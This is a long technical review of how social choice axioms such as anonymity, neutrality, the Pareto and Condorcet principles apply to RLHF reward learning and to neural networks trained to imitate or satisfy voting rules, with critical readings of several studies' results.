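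The rule satisfies both axioms. It also puts a response first whenever a majority of voters do, and never demotes a winner because a voter has moved it up. However, adding a requirement in this way can make a rule lose other properties. For example, the Kemeny rule, which picks the ranking that contradicts the fewest individual preferences, satisfies the Pareto principle in ordinary elections but not when restricted to linear rewards. Ge and colleagues emphasise that their results are theoretical and that they weren't trying to outperform existing RLHF.

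Their rule relies on the assumption that a linear reward can represent each voter's ranking. Otherwise there may be no linear reward that respects all unanimous preferences, and the rule returns nothing. Nasipuri and colleagues drop this assumption by letting each response depart from the linear formula by its own amount, called slack:

r(y) = θ₁x₁ + … + θ_d x_d + ε(y)

Their method chooses weights and slacks to minimize the total slack, while requiring the response that should rank higher in each pair to do so by at least a margin η. Each weight must lie between −1 and 1. The required pairs are all the unanimous preferences and as many majority preferences as possible, with some left out where there are cycles. This is a linear program, which computers can solve efficiently. The resulting rewards always satisfy the Pareto principle, the Condorcet principle and pairwise majority consistency.

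Suppose that, of the three responses at 0, 1 and 2, the one at 1 should rank first and the one at 2 second. A weight of η/2 gives them rewards of 0, η/2 and η. Adding a slack of 1.5η to the response at 1 raises its reward to 2η, which is enough to rank it first, η above the response at 2.

With m responses, the total slack never needs to exceed η times m²/4, rounded down. One can reach this bound by setting all weights to zero and spacing the rewards η apart in the required order, which amounts to looking up each reward in a table. For some data, even the best solution needs half that much slack. Nasipuri and colleagues note that the total stays below a constant if η is at most about 1/m², but this is mainly because a smaller margin η makes all the numbers smaller.

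A new response has no slack of its own, so developers can use only the linear part on it. The linear part may violate the axioms even when the full reward doesn't. A second version of the method therefore adds a penalty of λ times the amount by which the linear part misses each required margin. The total slack can then rise, but it never exceeds

(η + Δ√d) × m²/4

where Δ is the largest distance between the features of two responses in a required pair, and m²/4 is again rounded down. In simulations with 11 voters, 50 responses and 25 features, the linear part of this version reversed fewer required pairs than Bradley–Terry training, especially when voters disagreed more.

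Nasipuri and colleagues also used data from the Habermas Machine, a Google DeepMind system that helps groups find common ground. The data contain 2,710 sets of four statements written by a language model, each ranked by five people. They sampled 500 sets and converted each statement into 768 features. They repeated the test with fewer features. The table shows how many of the required pairs the linear rewards reversed.

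| Features | Unanimous pairs, Bradley–Terry | Unanimous pairs, slack method | All pairs, Bradley–Terry | All pairs, slack method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 768 | 2.24% | 0.44% | 17.51% | 1.39% |
| 500 | 3.34% | 5.07% | 20.50% | 13.31% |
| 250 | 6.29% | 8.04% | 23.91% | 20.60% |
| 150 | 8.34% | 9.26% | 25.71% | 23.48% |

With 768 features, the slack method cut the violation rate from 17.51% to 1.39%, removing about 92% of the violations. The paper calls this a 16.12% reduction, but the drop is 16.12 percentage points.

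With fewer features, the slack method still reversed fewer pairs overall than Bradley–Terry training, but it reversed more of the unanimous ones. This is probably because it penalises an error on a three-to-two vote as much as one on a five-to-zero vote. Bradley–Terry training uses all five judgments, so when two responses have equal rewards, a unanimous vote pushes those rewards apart five times as strongly as a three-to-two vote. A method designed around the axioms can therefore do worse than Bradley–Terry training on unanimity, the most compelling of them.

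The comparison has two other weaknesses. The researchers counted violations on the same pairs they used for fitting, so the figures don't show how well either reward ranks new statements, even though ranking new statements is the reason to use a linear reward. They also stopped the Bradley–Terry optimisation after at most 100 steps, which may have been too few for 768 weights. Still, the results confirm that violations occur with real preferences and an ordinary text representation, not only in constructed examples.

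### From the reward to the trained model

Researchers have used the axioms to identify precise faults in reward learning, and have found at least partial fixes for them by changing the labels, the data or the fitting method. But a correct ranking of responses doesn't determine how often the language model gives each one.

In the five-voter profile, every voter prefers b to c, and Bradley–Terry rewards satisfy the Pareto principle because b has a higher reward than c. If the starting model gives a, b and c equally often and the drift penalty has a strength of 1, the model after ideal training gives b 51% of the time, a 38% and c 11%. All five voters would prefer a model that gave b whenever this one gives c. With a penalty of 0.25, the share of c falls to 0.2%. If the starting model instead gives c 90% of the time, b 10% and a never, the trained model still gives c 66% of the time with a penalty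 of 1. The reward ranking is the same in all three cases.

Xiao and colleagues therefore propose axioms for the probabilities of a model's responses. For example, if three of five people prefer one of two responses, the model should give it 60% of the time. Under their strongest axiom, group preference matching, the model in the five-voter profile would give response a 60% of the time, b 40% and c never, matching the voters' first choices. They prove that RLHF can violate this axiom. It also conflicts with the Condorcet principle, under which the model would always give a, so developers must still choose between ideals when the axioms apply to behaviour instead of rewards.

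Conversely, a violation in the reward may hardly affect behaviour. In the six-response example, the reward of c′ is 0.04 lower than that of c, but both are far below that of a. If the starting model gives all six responses equally often and the penalty is 0.1, the trained model gives c or c′ about once in 10,000 answers. If the same error were between the two best responses, and the others were as rare as c and c′ are here, then in 59% of its answers the model would give the one of the two that everybody likes less.

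## Experiments with networks trained to imitate voting rules

Some researchers train a neural network on examples of a voting rule's decisions and then measure how often the network satisfies the axioms. Since Plurality, Borda and Copeland always satisfy anonymity and neutrality, any violation by a network trained on one of these rules comes from the network or its training.

### Small networks that drifted towards Borda

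In *Neural networks would 'vote' according to Borda's Rule*, Burka, Puppe and colleagues (2016) trained networks with a single hidden layer of 5 to 30 neurons. Their elections had 7, 9 or 11 voters with random rankings and three to five alternatives. They taught some networks to elect the Condorcet winner, some the Borda winner and some the Plurality winner, using samples of 1,000 to 10,000 profiles. The table shows how often the trained networks chose a winner of each rule in elections with seven voters and five alternatives.

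| Trained to elect | Plurality winner chosen | Borda winner chosen | Copeland winner chosen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Condorcet winner | 76% | 97% | 89% |
| Borda winner | 75% | 98% | 89% |
| Plurality winner | 79% | 97% | 89% |

The three rows are almost the same, and Borda fits best in each. Several rules elect the same alternative on most profiles, which makes the differences look smaller than they are. On profiles with 11 voters and three alternatives where the Condorcet and Borda winners differed, networks trained to elect the Condorcet winner did so only 19% of the time and elected the Borda winner the other 81%. With seven voters, however, they elected the Condorcet winner 77% of the time.

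The form of the input helps to explain the drift. Burka and colleagues encoded each ballot as a list of pairwise comparisons, with a 1 if the voter preferred the first alternative in the pair to the second and a 0 otherwise. An alternative's Borda score is the number of comparisons it wins, so a network can compute it by addition. A first place is harder to detect because the alternative has to win all its comparisons on the same ballot. With 11 voters and five alternatives, there are 55 possible first places to check, but the network had 15 hidden neurons. Burka and colleagues caution that their result may show only that such networks suit Borda's linear structure.

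In *Voting* (2020; journal version 2022), the same team replaced these results with new ones for samples of up to 3,000 profiles. With 11 voters and four alternatives, networks trained on Condorcet winners behaved most like Borda until the sample exceeded about 1,100 profiles. At 3,000, they agreed with Copeland on 97% of profiles and with Borda on 91%. With five alternatives, they still agreed with Borda slightly more often at 3,000. Networks trained on Plurality were closer to Borda at every sample size. Adding a second hidden layer made almost no difference.

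Testing for anonymity and neutrality cannot reveal this kind of error. If a network trained to imitate Plurality learned Borda perfectly instead, it would score 100% on both axioms and on the Pareto principle, but it would elect the wrong alternative on many profiles.

### Networks that ignore the order of the ballots

Anil and Bao (2021), in *Learning to Elect*, used far larger networks, with about 10 million parameters each, and elections with up to 99 voters and 29 candidates. Three of their four designs ignore the order of the ballots. The simplest, DeepSets, passes each ballot through the same small network, pools the results and passes the pool through a second network. Reshuffling the ballots can't change the pooled result, so the network is anonymous whatever it learns. The other two, the Set Transformer and the Graph Isomorphism Network, also compare ballots with one another before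 pooling. For comparison, they trained the fourth design, an ordinary network of similar size, for three times as long. The table gives the share of test elections in which each network picked the right winner.

| Network | Plurality | Borda | Copeland |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set Transformer | 100% | 99% | 82% |
| Graph Isomorphism Network | 100% | 99% | 81% |
| DeepSets | 100% | 96% | 83% |
| Ordinary network | 100% | 95% | 81% |

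Plurality, which the earlier networks never learned, was now the easiest rule. One reason is that the networks received much more training, about 20 million elections for each order-insensitive network. Another is that the encoding directly marks each voter's first-ranked candidate, so Plurality scores can also be computed by addition. Copeland remains difficult because a network must determine the winner of each majority contest before counting wins, and 29 candidates form 406 pairs.

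The same networks did much better on real preferences about sushi, puzzles and films, where the order-insensitive designs matched the Copeland rule 98 to 100% of the time. Anil and Bao suggest that the winners of their artificial elections are harder to determine. The real elections also had at most ten candidates.

The main advantage of ignoring the order of the ballots was that a network could handle more voters than it was trained on. The Set Transformer still found the Borda winner 99% of the time with 150 to 199 voters, twice as many as in training, whereas the ordinary network has a fixed number of inputs and can't accept the extra ballots. But these designs guarantee only anonymity, so a network can treat all voters equally and still favour the first alternative on the list. Such a preference, if slight, would matter most in tied elections, which Anil and Bao left out of the Plurality,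 Borda and Copeland tests. *Learning Resilient Elections with Adversarial GNNs* (2026) proves both anonymity and neutrality for a design based on graphs.

### Measuring the axioms in trained networks

In their first experiment, Hornischer and Terzopoulou tested whether accurate networks also satisfy the axioms. They trained three kinds of network on Plurality, Borda and Copeland, with up to 77 voters and seven alternatives.

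The multilayer perceptron is the ordinary kind of network, and reads the whole profile as one list of 3,773 numbers. The convolutional network treats the profile as an image, with a column for each voter and a row for each rank, and looks for patterns along the columns and rows. The word-embedding classifier treats each ranking as a word, converts it into a list of 200 numbers and averages these lists over the voters, which makes it anonymous by design. The networks have about 0.5, 1.8 and 1.2 million parameters. (The paper describes the perceptron as having four hidden layers, but its exact parameter count fits two. This matters little, since perceptrons with two, four and six hidden layers reached similar accuracy.)

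Each network trained on 3 million artificial profiles, generated in one of four ways. In the impartial culture model, all rankings are equally likely. In the urn model, voters draw rankings from an urn, and extra copies of each drawn ranking go back in, so later voters are more likely to draw it too. In the Mallows model, voters' rankings are random variations on one reference ranking. In the Euclidean model, voters and alternatives are random points on a plane, and voters rank nearer alternatives higher.

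Accuracy is the share of test profiles on which the network outputs exactly the same set of winners as the rule. To measure satisfaction of an axiom, Hornischer and Terzopoulou sampled 400 profiles to which the axiom applied. For anonymity, they tried 50 random reshufflings of the voters on each profile, and for neutrality, 50 random renamings of the alternatives. A network satisfied the axiom on a profile only if it passed all 50 checks. For independence, they tried 256 altered profiles for every pair of a winner and a loser. They then subtracted the network's score from the rule's score, so a positive difference means the network scored lower than the rule.

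The networks learned Plurality most accurately and Copeland least. The table compares their axiom scores with those of the rules when all rankings were equally likely. The other three ways of generating profiles gave similar results.

| Axiom | Trained on Plurality | Trained on Borda | Trained on Copeland |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anonymity | Large losses, except by design | Large losses, except by design | Large losses, except by design |
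| Neutrality | Large losses | Large losses | Large losses |
| Pareto principle | No loss | No loss | No loss |
| Condorcet principle | Gains, but a loss for the convolutional network | Gain for the perceptron only | Small losses |
| Independence | About the same | About the same, but a gain for the convolutional network | Gains |

The word-embedding classifier trained on Plurality picked the right winners on 95.4% of profiles, but it violated neutrality on 19.5%, meaning that its choice depended on the alternatives' names. The sampling procedure, as described, includes profiles with a single alternative, where neutrality can't be violated. If these made up a seventh of the test, the violation rate on the others was about 23%.

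The perceptron and the convolutional network usually lost more neutrality than anonymity. Hornischer and Terzopoulou see this as an inherent tendency to favor anonymity in the well-known conflict between the two axioms. But that conflict arises only for rules that must always choose a single winner. These networks could declare ties, and the rules they were learning satisfy both axioms, so the networks did not have to sacrifice one axiom for the other.

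The perfect Pareto scores are weak evidence that the networks can detect unanimity. Large groups are almost never unanimous about random rankings, so nearly all the impartial-culture profiles in this test must have had fewer than ten voters. A network can also avoid dominated alternatives without detecting unanimity, by electing alternatives that many voters rank highly. Detecting unanimity is harder. When Burka and colleagues trained networks to identify the dominated alternative among five, with 11 voters, the networks succeeded 73% of the time with 15 hidden neurons and 85% with 30.

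Similar caution applies to the gains. One network trained on Plurality satisfied the Condorcet principle on 79.75% of the relevant profiles, against 73.25% for Plurality itself. With 400 profiles per score, chance would produce a gap this large between equally good rules about one time in 30, and the experiment included many such comparisons. If the gain is real, it could be because the network behaves slightly more like Borda, which elects Condorcet winners more often than Plurality does.

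The same drift could explain why all the networks trained on Copeland scored higher than Copeland on independence, an axiom that Borda also satisfies more often than Copeland. The networks scored higher only because they sometimes failed to reproduce the rule. If independence is read as interpretability, as proposed, these errors made the networks more interpretable than Copeland, even though one can explain Copeland in a sentence and nobody can read a rule off half a million parameters.

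### Right for the wrong reasons?

Hornischer and Terzopoulou conclude that the networks are not correct for the right reasons, and describe "a disconnect between mimicking outcomes and reasoning".

However, the symmetry tests are much stricter than the accuracy test, so a network that is nearly always consistent can get a poor score. If a network has a 99% chance of passing each check, independently of the others, its chance of passing all 50 is 0.99^50, or about 61%.

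In a footnote, Hornischer and Terzopoulou offer two readings of their results. The results could be seen as surprisingly bad, because a network with such high accuracy should have learned the idea of the rule, including its symmetry. They could also be seen as surprisingly good, because accuracy requires one correct answer per profile, while the symmetry tests require the correct answer on 50 versions of it. Hornischer and Terzopoulou add that the violations are real under either reading, so users can't be highly certain that a network will give the desired answer when voters or alternatives change places.

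The neutrality violations also don't show that a network reached its correct answers for the wrong reasons. Plurality is neutral, so a network that fails the neutrality test must have named the wrong winners on the original profile or one of its renamed versions. These are ordinary mistakes, which the test finds more often because it looks at 51 related profiles instead of one. Conversely, a table listing the right winners for every profile would pass every test without any reasoning.

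The figures suggest that the word-embedding classifier had learned much of the symmetry. When all rankings are equally likely, a renamed profile is as typical as the original, so the network should also be right on about 95% of the renamed versions. If its mistakes on them were random, it would have passed the neutrality test on a little under half of the profiles, even allowing for the few possible renamings of small profiles. It passed on 80.5%, so its mistakes must cluster on certain profiles, probably those with ties or near-ties.

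Defenders of the original conclusion can reply that the mistakes are still evidence of how the network reaches its answers. Someone who counts first places gives the same answer after the candidates change names, even in a close race. If a network's answer changes, the names affected it, so the network was doing something other than counting. This is a fair point about close races, but it doesn't show that the network also relies on names when one candidate is far ahead.

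The tests are also more lenient than the axioms, because they cover only a sample of the possible changes. If 1% of the reshufflings of the voters change the result, a test of 50 random reshufflings will miss all of these about 61% of the time and count the axiom as satisfied. With 77 voters there are more than 10^113 reshufflings, so the true share of profiles without any violation may be well below the reported score.

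### Adding renamed copies to the training data

A common way to teach a network a symmetry is data augmentation, which adds altered copies of the training examples. If alternative a wins in a profile, developers can swap a and b on every ballot and add the new profile with b as the winner. With five alternatives, renaming them gives 120 versions of each profile, and developers don't have to recompute the winners.

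Hornischer and Terzopoulou tested this in their second experiment, with up to 55 voters and five alternatives. In one version, they trained a network on a set of profiles and then duplicated the network. They continued training the original on copies of those profiles with the alternatives renamed, and the duplicate on the same number of new profiles. In the other version, they varied the share of new profiles in each training batch and filled the rest with renamed copies. They also ran both versions with reshuffled voters.

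Augmentation generally did not reduce accuracy, and it greatly reduced the number of new profiles needed. With 10% new profiles and 90% renamed copies, the perceptron and the word-embedding classifier were about as accurate as with new profiles alone. With less than 10% new profiles, both accuracy and neutrality were poor.

But the copies did not reliably improve the symmetry scores more than new profiles did. In the first version, the convolutional network and the word-embedding classifier were almost always less neutral after training on copies, while the results for the perceptron were mixed. In the second version, with negligible exceptions, neutrality either stayed stable or was highest without copies. Hornischer and Terzopoulou conclude that networks don't seem to learn voting principles from examples.

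The experiment's design doesn't support such a general conclusion. If all rankings are equally likely, a random sample is as likely to contain any renamed version of a profile as the original. Adding renamed copies therefore provides nothing that new profiles would not, and the copies are less varied. Renaming should help more when the original data favour certain names. *What Voting Rules Actually Do* (2025), which trains a network to elect committees, renames the alternatives at random for this reason. One of its sources of profiles produces only the ranking a₁, a₂, a₃ and so on, and a network trained on it without renaming would learn to always elect the first few alternatives.

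Real elections are closer to that case. If a party's candidate appears first on the list and usually wins, a network could learn to favour the first position instead of counting votes. Renamed copies would break the link between position and success, and developers can't simply generate new elections.

### What the experiments can show about bias

These experiments usefully isolate one source of bias. The voters are artificial, no group is at a disadvantage, and every label comes from a symmetric rule. The networks still treated voters and alternatives unequally, so clean data do not guarantee equal treatment. An audit of the training data alone, or of accuracy alone, would have missed the problem.

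The scores do not show whether the unequal treatment consistently favours anyone. Two networks that make mistakes only when alternatives tie can get the same neutrality score even if one always elects the tied alternative listed first and the other picks irregularly, depending on the exact arrangement of the ballots. Only the first gives some alternatives a lasting advantage. Counting how often each alternative wins across many random profiles would tell the two networks apart. A similar count for voters would show whether ballots in some positions are decisive more often than others.

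The size of the losses is also uncertain. Hornischer and Terzopoulou report their main results for a single random seed, the number that fixes the random choices in training. When they separately trained the word-embedding classifier ten times on Plurality, its accuracy ranged from 95.8% to 99.9%. A network at the top of that range would make far fewer mistakes for the neutrality test to detect. The general pattern is more reliable, because it appeared with all three rules and all four kinds of profile.

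The results are harder to extend to today's AI systems. Hornischer and Terzopoulou ran all their experiments on a laptop, and their networks have to turn ballots into winners in one pass. A current language model can write a short program that counts the ballots, and a correct counting program satisfies both axioms exactly. Research on language models in elections often gives them a role other than counting, such as casting ballots in *Do Large Language Model Voters Strategize?* (2026).

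The networks in these experiments receive the ballots as input and aggregate them each time they run. In RLHF, the reward model receives a prompt and a response, and the annotators' judgments influence it only through training. To test the model for anonymity in the same way, an auditor would have to swap all of one annotator's judgments with another's and retrain it. With the standard loss, the model would pass, apart from the effects of chance and data order, even if some annotators had contributed many more judgments than others.

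## Experiments with networks trained to satisfy the axioms

Networks that imitate Plurality, Borda or Copeland often violate anonymity and neutrality even when they usually pick the right winners. In their third experiment, Hornischer and Terzopoulou instead trained a network on the axioms themselves. This experiment is the basis of their claim that axioms can improve a network with regard to bias, fairness, value alignment and interpretability.

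### From an axiom to a loss function

Training changes a network's weights in many small steps to reduce a number called the loss. An axiom is either satisfied or violated, and a small change in the weights usually doesn't alter which. Whether the axiom is satisfied therefore can't serve as the loss, because it doesn't indicate which changes would help. Hornischer and Terzopoulou instead designed penalties that vary gradually with the network's output.

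Their networks give each alternative x a score s(x). The winning probability of x is p(x) = 1/(1 + e^−s(x)), and x wins if p(x) is above 0.5. Some penalties compare two sets of scores, which first have to become shares that add up to 1. The usual way is to make the share q(x) proportional to e^s(x). The Kullback–Leibler divergence then measures how far apart two sets of shares are:

KL(q, q′) = Σ q(x) log(q(x)/q′(x))

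It is zero if the shares are the same. The penalties on a profile are:

- Anonymity: (1/N) Σ KL(q, q_r), where q_r contains the shares after the r-th of N random reshufflings of the voters.
- Condorcet principle: −log q(a), where a is the Condorcet winner, or 0 if there is none.
- Pareto principle: Σ p(y), with one term for each pair x, y such that every voter ranks x above y.
- Independence: Σ KL(q^xy, q_r^xy), with one term for each of N randomly chosen pairs x, y. Here q^xy contains the shares of x and y alone, and q_r^xy contains their shares after a random reordering of every ballot that keeps the order of x and y.
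- No winner: max(0.5 − p_max, 0), where p_max is the highest winning probability.

A network might give a, b and c the scores 2, 1 and −1 on the five-voter profile in which three voters rank a, b, c and two rank b, c, a. The winning probabilities are then 0.88, 0.73 and 0.27, so a and b both win. The Condorcet winner, a, has a share of 0.71, so the Condorcet penalty is 0.35. Every voter ranks b above c, so the Pareto penalty is 0.27. The no-winner penalty is 0. If swapping the ballots of voters 1 and 5 also swaps the scores of a and b, this adds a term of 0.45 to the anonymity penalty.

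Yet the network elected a and b both times and never elected c, so it passed this anonymity check and satisfied the Pareto principle. A network can also violate an axiom and receive only a small penalty. Suppose the scores of a, b and c are 0.1, 0.05 and −1, and a reshuffling changes the score of b to −0.05. The penalty is only 0.001, but b no longer wins, which violates anonymity.

A low penalty therefore doesn't guarantee that a network satisfies the axiom. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* warns that such soft constraints may fail silently, and gives an example from auction design. Researchers train auction networks with a penalty for the most a bidder could gain by lying, and use a search to estimate that gain. If the search misses the most profitable lie, the auction appears to give bidders little reason to lie until a more thorough search finds it.

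### Symmetry by design

Designers can avoid this problem for some axioms by building a network that can't violate them. A function is invariant under a change to its input if the output stays the same, and equivariant if the output changes in the same way as the input. An anonymous rule is invariant when the voters are reordered, and a neutral rule is equivariant when the alternatives are renamed. *Objective Social Choice* (2020) sets out these two requirements for a learned voting rule, citing work on Deep Sets, the order-insensitive networks that Anil and Bao also used.

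Hornischer and Terzopoulou's word-embedding classifier meets the first requirement because its later layers receive only the average of the voters' lists of numbers, (v₁ + … + vₙ)/n, which does not depend on the order of the voters.

For neutrality, they run the trained network on every renamed version of the profile, translate the scores back to the original names and average them:

s̄(x) = (1/m!) Σ s_σ(σ(x))

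The sum runs over all m! renamings σ, and s_σ(σ(x)) is the score of x under its new name in the renamed profile. Renaming the alternatives beforehand only reorders the terms of the sum, so each alternative keeps its average.

Suppose two voters disagree about a and b, and an anonymous network gives a score of 1 to whichever alternative is named a and −0.4 to the other. Without averaging, a wins because of its name. With averaging, both get 0.3 and tie. But if the scores were 0.4 and −1, both would get −0.3 and nobody would win. The no-winner penalty would not prevent this, because it applies to the scores before averaging.

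Averaging over all renamings of five alternatives takes 120 runs per election. Averaging over all reshufflings of 55 voters is impossible, so for their other two networks, the multilayer perceptron and the convolutional network, Hornischer and Terzopoulou tried a random sample of 12 renamings with 10 reshufflings each. Sampling does not guarantee either axiom, and the perceptron with sampling satisfied anonymity on 89.8% of profiles and neutrality on 86.8%.

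*Learning Resilient Elections with Adversarial GNNs* avoids the repeated runs by representing the election as a graph with a node for each voter and each candidate. The network is equivariant under any relabelling of the nodes and discards the voter nodes at the end, so the result is anonymous and neutral.

### Hornischer and Terzopoulou's third experiment

Each network trained on 3 million random profiles with up to 55 voters and five alternatives. Training minimised the sum of the penalties and did not use an existing rule's winners as targets. The perceptron and the convolutional network used all five penalties. The word-embedding classifier used only three, for violating the Condorcet principle, violating the Pareto principle and naming no winner, because this combination worked best in a separate comparison.

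The classifier with neutrality averaging did best. The table compares it with some of the 16 known rules tested, for the case where all rankings were equally likely. Every rule in the table, including the network, scored 100 on anonymity, neutrality and the Pareto principle.

| Rule | Condorcet principle | Independence | Average of all five axioms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Voting | 100 | 43.0 | 88.6 |
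| Weak Nanson | 100 | 40.0 | 88.0 |
| Best network | 96.8 | 41.2 | 87.6 |
| Borda | 95.5 | 37.2 | 86.5 |
| Copeland | 100 | 28.0 | 85.6 |
| Plurality | 80.2 | 28.5 | 81.8 |

Stable Voting, a recent rule by Wesley Holliday and Eric Pacuit, elects the Condorcet winner if there is one. Otherwise, roughly, it finds the largest margin by which an alternative x beats a rival y, counting only pairs where x would also win if y withdrew, and elects that x. Weak Nanson repeatedly removes the alternatives with below-average Borda scores. Two other known rules also finished slightly ahead of the network.

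Much of the network's score comes from its design. Without neutrality averaging, the same classifier satisfied neutrality on only 72.5% of profiles and averaged 81.7 overall. The perceptron and the convolutional network averaged about 77 in their plain form. Although their training penalized violations of anonymity, they satisfied it on 78% and 85% of profiles, respectively.

The order at the top is uncertain because each independence score comes from 400 profiles, which gives it a standard error of about 2.5 points. This amounts to an error of about half a point in the overall average. Hornischer and Terzopoulou also repeated the evaluation five times and tried three other ways of generating profiles.

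| Source of profiles | Network, one run | Stable Voting, one run | Network, mean of five | Stable Voting, mean of five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All rankings equally likely | 87.6 | 88.6 | 88.5 | 88.1 |
| Mallows model | 88.2 | 87.8 | 87.3 | 87.6 |
| Urn model | 86.5 | 87.6 | 86.8 | 87.8 |
| Euclidean model | 88.0 | 87.9 | 88.6 | 87.8 |

Repetition reversed the order in the first two rows. The network is about as good as the best known rules by this measure, but the data don't show that it is better.

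Hornischer and Terzopoulou also describe the network's rule as substantially different from existing ones. When all rankings were equally likely, the most similar existing rule was Black's, which elects the Condorcet winner if there is one and the Borda winner otherwise. Its set of winners differed from the network's on 9% of profiles. With the Euclidean model, the most similar rule was Stable Voting, which differed from the network on 7.8% of profiles.

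Most of these differences concern ties. On 7.2% of profiles, either the network or Black's rule elected all of the other's winners plus at least one more alternative. Each elected an alternative that the other rejected on only 1.8% of profiles. Some of the differences are also mistakes by the network, which failed to elect the Condorcet winner alone on 3.2% of the profiles that had one.

In one profile with eight voters, the network elected only *a*, while Borda, Copeland, Black's rule and Stable Voting elected only *b*. The voters split four to four between *a* and *b*, and *b* led by 21 Borda points to 20. The network's winning probabilities were 0.51 for *a* and 0.49 for *b*, so a slight change in its weights could have reversed the result.

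### How the average weighs the axioms

The average gives each axiom a weight of one fifth, which needs justification. Without independence, Copeland averages 100, the network 99.2 and Borda 98.9. The network overtakes Copeland once independence has more than about 6% of the weight, if the other four axioms share the rest equally. In the five repeated runs, it overtakes Stable Voting at about 13%. The network's rank therefore depends mainly on its independence score, which stands for interpretability under the proposed reading.

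A dictatorship, such as the rule "elect voter 1's favourite", does fairly well on this average. This rule scores 100 on neutrality, the Pareto principle and independence. With profile sizes drawn as in the experiment, it would score about 22 on anonymity and nearly 60 on the Condorcet principle, largely because many profiles have only one or two alternatives. Its average would be about 76, close to the plain convolutional network's 76.8. Averaging allows good scores on some axioms to offset a failure that would be unacceptable in a real election.

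As in the first experiment, the perfect Pareto scores come mostly from very small electorates. With up to 55 voters and five alternatives, only about one random profile in 20 contains a unanimous preference. Around nine tenths of those profiles have five voters or fewer, and more than a quarter have one. With one voter, the Pareto principle requires only that the rule elect that voter's favourite.

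Hornischer and Terzopoulou trained a classifier for three further rounds of 20,000 steps each, adding the independence penalty in the last round. The longer training raised one score but lowered another.

| Stage | Condorcet principle | Independence | Average of all five axioms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 97.5 | 46.0 | 88.7 |
| After round 1 | 100 | 38.5 | 87.7 |
| After round 2 | 100 | 34.8 | 87.0 |
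| After round 3, with independence penalty | 100 | 31.8 | 86.3 |

The classifier came to satisfy the Condorcet principle on every test profile, but its average fell. The final version would suit someone who cares mainly about majorities, and the first someone who cares mainly about independence. The penalty for violating independence did not stop the decline, so it may be a poor substitute for the axiom.

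Training with only independence and the no-winner penalty confirms this suspicion. The loss fell almost to zero, but the resulting rule did poorly on the axioms. The network probably avoided the penalty by ignoring the ballots. If it did, neutrality averaging would give all alternatives the same score, so either all of them would win or none would.

### Adding an axiom to a trained network

In *DeepVoting*, Matone, Abramowitz and colleagues (2024) first trained networks to imitate known voting rules and then adjusted them to satisfy a further axiom. The networks output a lottery over the candidates. Their input is one or more tables showing who wins each majority contest, how many voters prefer each candidate to each other one, or how many voters put each candidate in each rank. These tables don't record who cast which ballot, so the networks are anonymous by design, and the input is the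 same size for any number of voters.

Giving a network the table of majority contests makes some rules much easier to learn. With 44 voters and 11 candidates, a network with about 100,000 parameters found the Copeland winner every time, whereas the far larger networks of Anil and Bao reached 83% at best. But building the table already completes most of the computation needed to find that winner, and the table can also omit information that a rule needs. For example, the ballots abc, bac and cab produce the same pairwise counts as abc, abc and cba, but plurality ties all three candidates in the first case and elects a in the second.

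The further axiom, Participation, requires that no voter ever get a better result by abstaining. Matone and colleagues compared the lottery on each profile with the lotteries that result when one voter abstains, and added a penalty based on the difference. In the version that used all the tables, the Participation penalty of the network trained on Copeland then fell from 0.222 to zero on 1,056 test profiles. Its error, the average difference between its probabilities and Copeland's, rose only from 0 to 0.005. They see this as a promising way to make rules more resistant to strategic abstention. But no rule that always elects the Condorcet winner can satisfy Participation with this many voters and candidates, so the network must either miss some Condorcet winners or violate Participation on profiles outside the test.

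Other networks reached a low penalty by ignoring the ballots. The adjustment reduced the Participation penalty of a network trained on Borda from pairwise counts from 0.296 to zero, but raised its error from 0.009 to 0.162. A network that gives all 11 candidates the same chance has an error of 20/121, or 0.165, when the rule names one winner. The adjusted network was therefore close to an equal lottery, which satisfies Participation because no ballot has any effect.

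The penalty formula may have encouraged this. As printed, it measures how much a voter gains by voting, when it should measure the gain from abstaining. The code may have had the same error, since a network that had learned Plurality almost perfectly got a penalty of 0.247, although Plurality satisfies Participation.

### Networks that elect committees

*What Voting Rules Actually Do* tests rules that elect several winners against 13 axioms. Some of these axioms extend the Pareto and Condorcet principles to committees, and others require proportional representation. The researchers chose only axioms they could check on one profile at a time, which excludes anonymity, neutrality and independence.

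For each random profile of 50 voters, the researchers searched all possible committees for one that violated the fewest axioms and trained a network to choose it, rather than turning the axioms into penalties. They used 25,000 training profiles for each combination of committee size, number of alternatives and source of profiles. The table shows how often different methods violated the axioms with seven alternatives. The last column gives the average violation rate for the 12 axioms other than the Condorcet principle.

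| Method | All 13 axioms | Condorcet principle | Other 12 axioms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fewest violations possible | 0.9% | 3.6% | 0.7% |
| Network | 1.7% | 1.5% | 1.7% |
| Borda | 2.1% | 12.5% | 1.3% |
| Random committee | 23.7% | 84.5% | 18.6% |

The network had fewer violations overall than any of the 14 known rules, but it beat Borda only because of the Condorcet principle. Borda had fewer violations across the other 12 axioms combined. The network violated the Condorcet principle less often than the best possible committees, because those committees sometimes violate it to satisfy several other axioms.

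The researchers also trained networks on only six of the axioms, which together imply the other seven. These networks violated the six axioms 6.9% of the time, compared with 2.8% for the networks trained on all 13. The seven implied axioms are logically redundant, but they apparently help a network learn when it can't satisfy the six stronger ones.

The network's advantage over Borda disappeared on real preferences. The published article reports that with seven alternatives, the network violated the axioms 10.2% of the time, against 30.3% for random committees. The extended version also gives Borda's figure, 3.0%. Borda was ahead by a similar margin with five and six alternatives. There were only 56 real profiles, but the gaps are large and suggest that the network had learned patterns in the artificial profiles that real preferences lack.

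### Principles in place of explanations

Hornischer and Terzopoulou acknowledge that voting systems should be transparent and that neural networks are opaque. They reply that the new rules, even if also opaque, ensure "high adherence to key normative principles". On this view, voters don't need to follow the computation if they know which principles the result satisfies.

The reply is strongest for anonymity and neutrality, because the design of the best network guarantees both on every profile, and nobody has to inspect the weights to confirm this. For the Condorcet principle, there is only a success rate measured on artificial profiles, whereas Stable Voting and Copeland are proven to satisfy it. The network violates independence, the axiom meant to express interpretability, on more than half of the profiles. Neutrality averaging also makes its choices harder to trace, since each result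 combines 120 runs of an opaque network.

Election officials could check the ballots for a Condorcet winner and overrule the network whenever it elects someone else. The combined rule would always satisfy the Condorcet principle. But the network would then affect the outcome only on profiles without a Condorcet winner, where, whoever wins, some majority prefers another candidate and the losing side has most reason to ask for an explanation.

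Matone and colleagues agree that implementing a known rule directly may often be better. They defend less explainable rules for uses such as recommender systems, where designers want to optimise an objective and limit the worst outcomes. That defence is reasonable when a bad choice wastes a few minutes of a user's time, but it doesn't extend to public elections or to deciding whose values a widely used chatbot follows.

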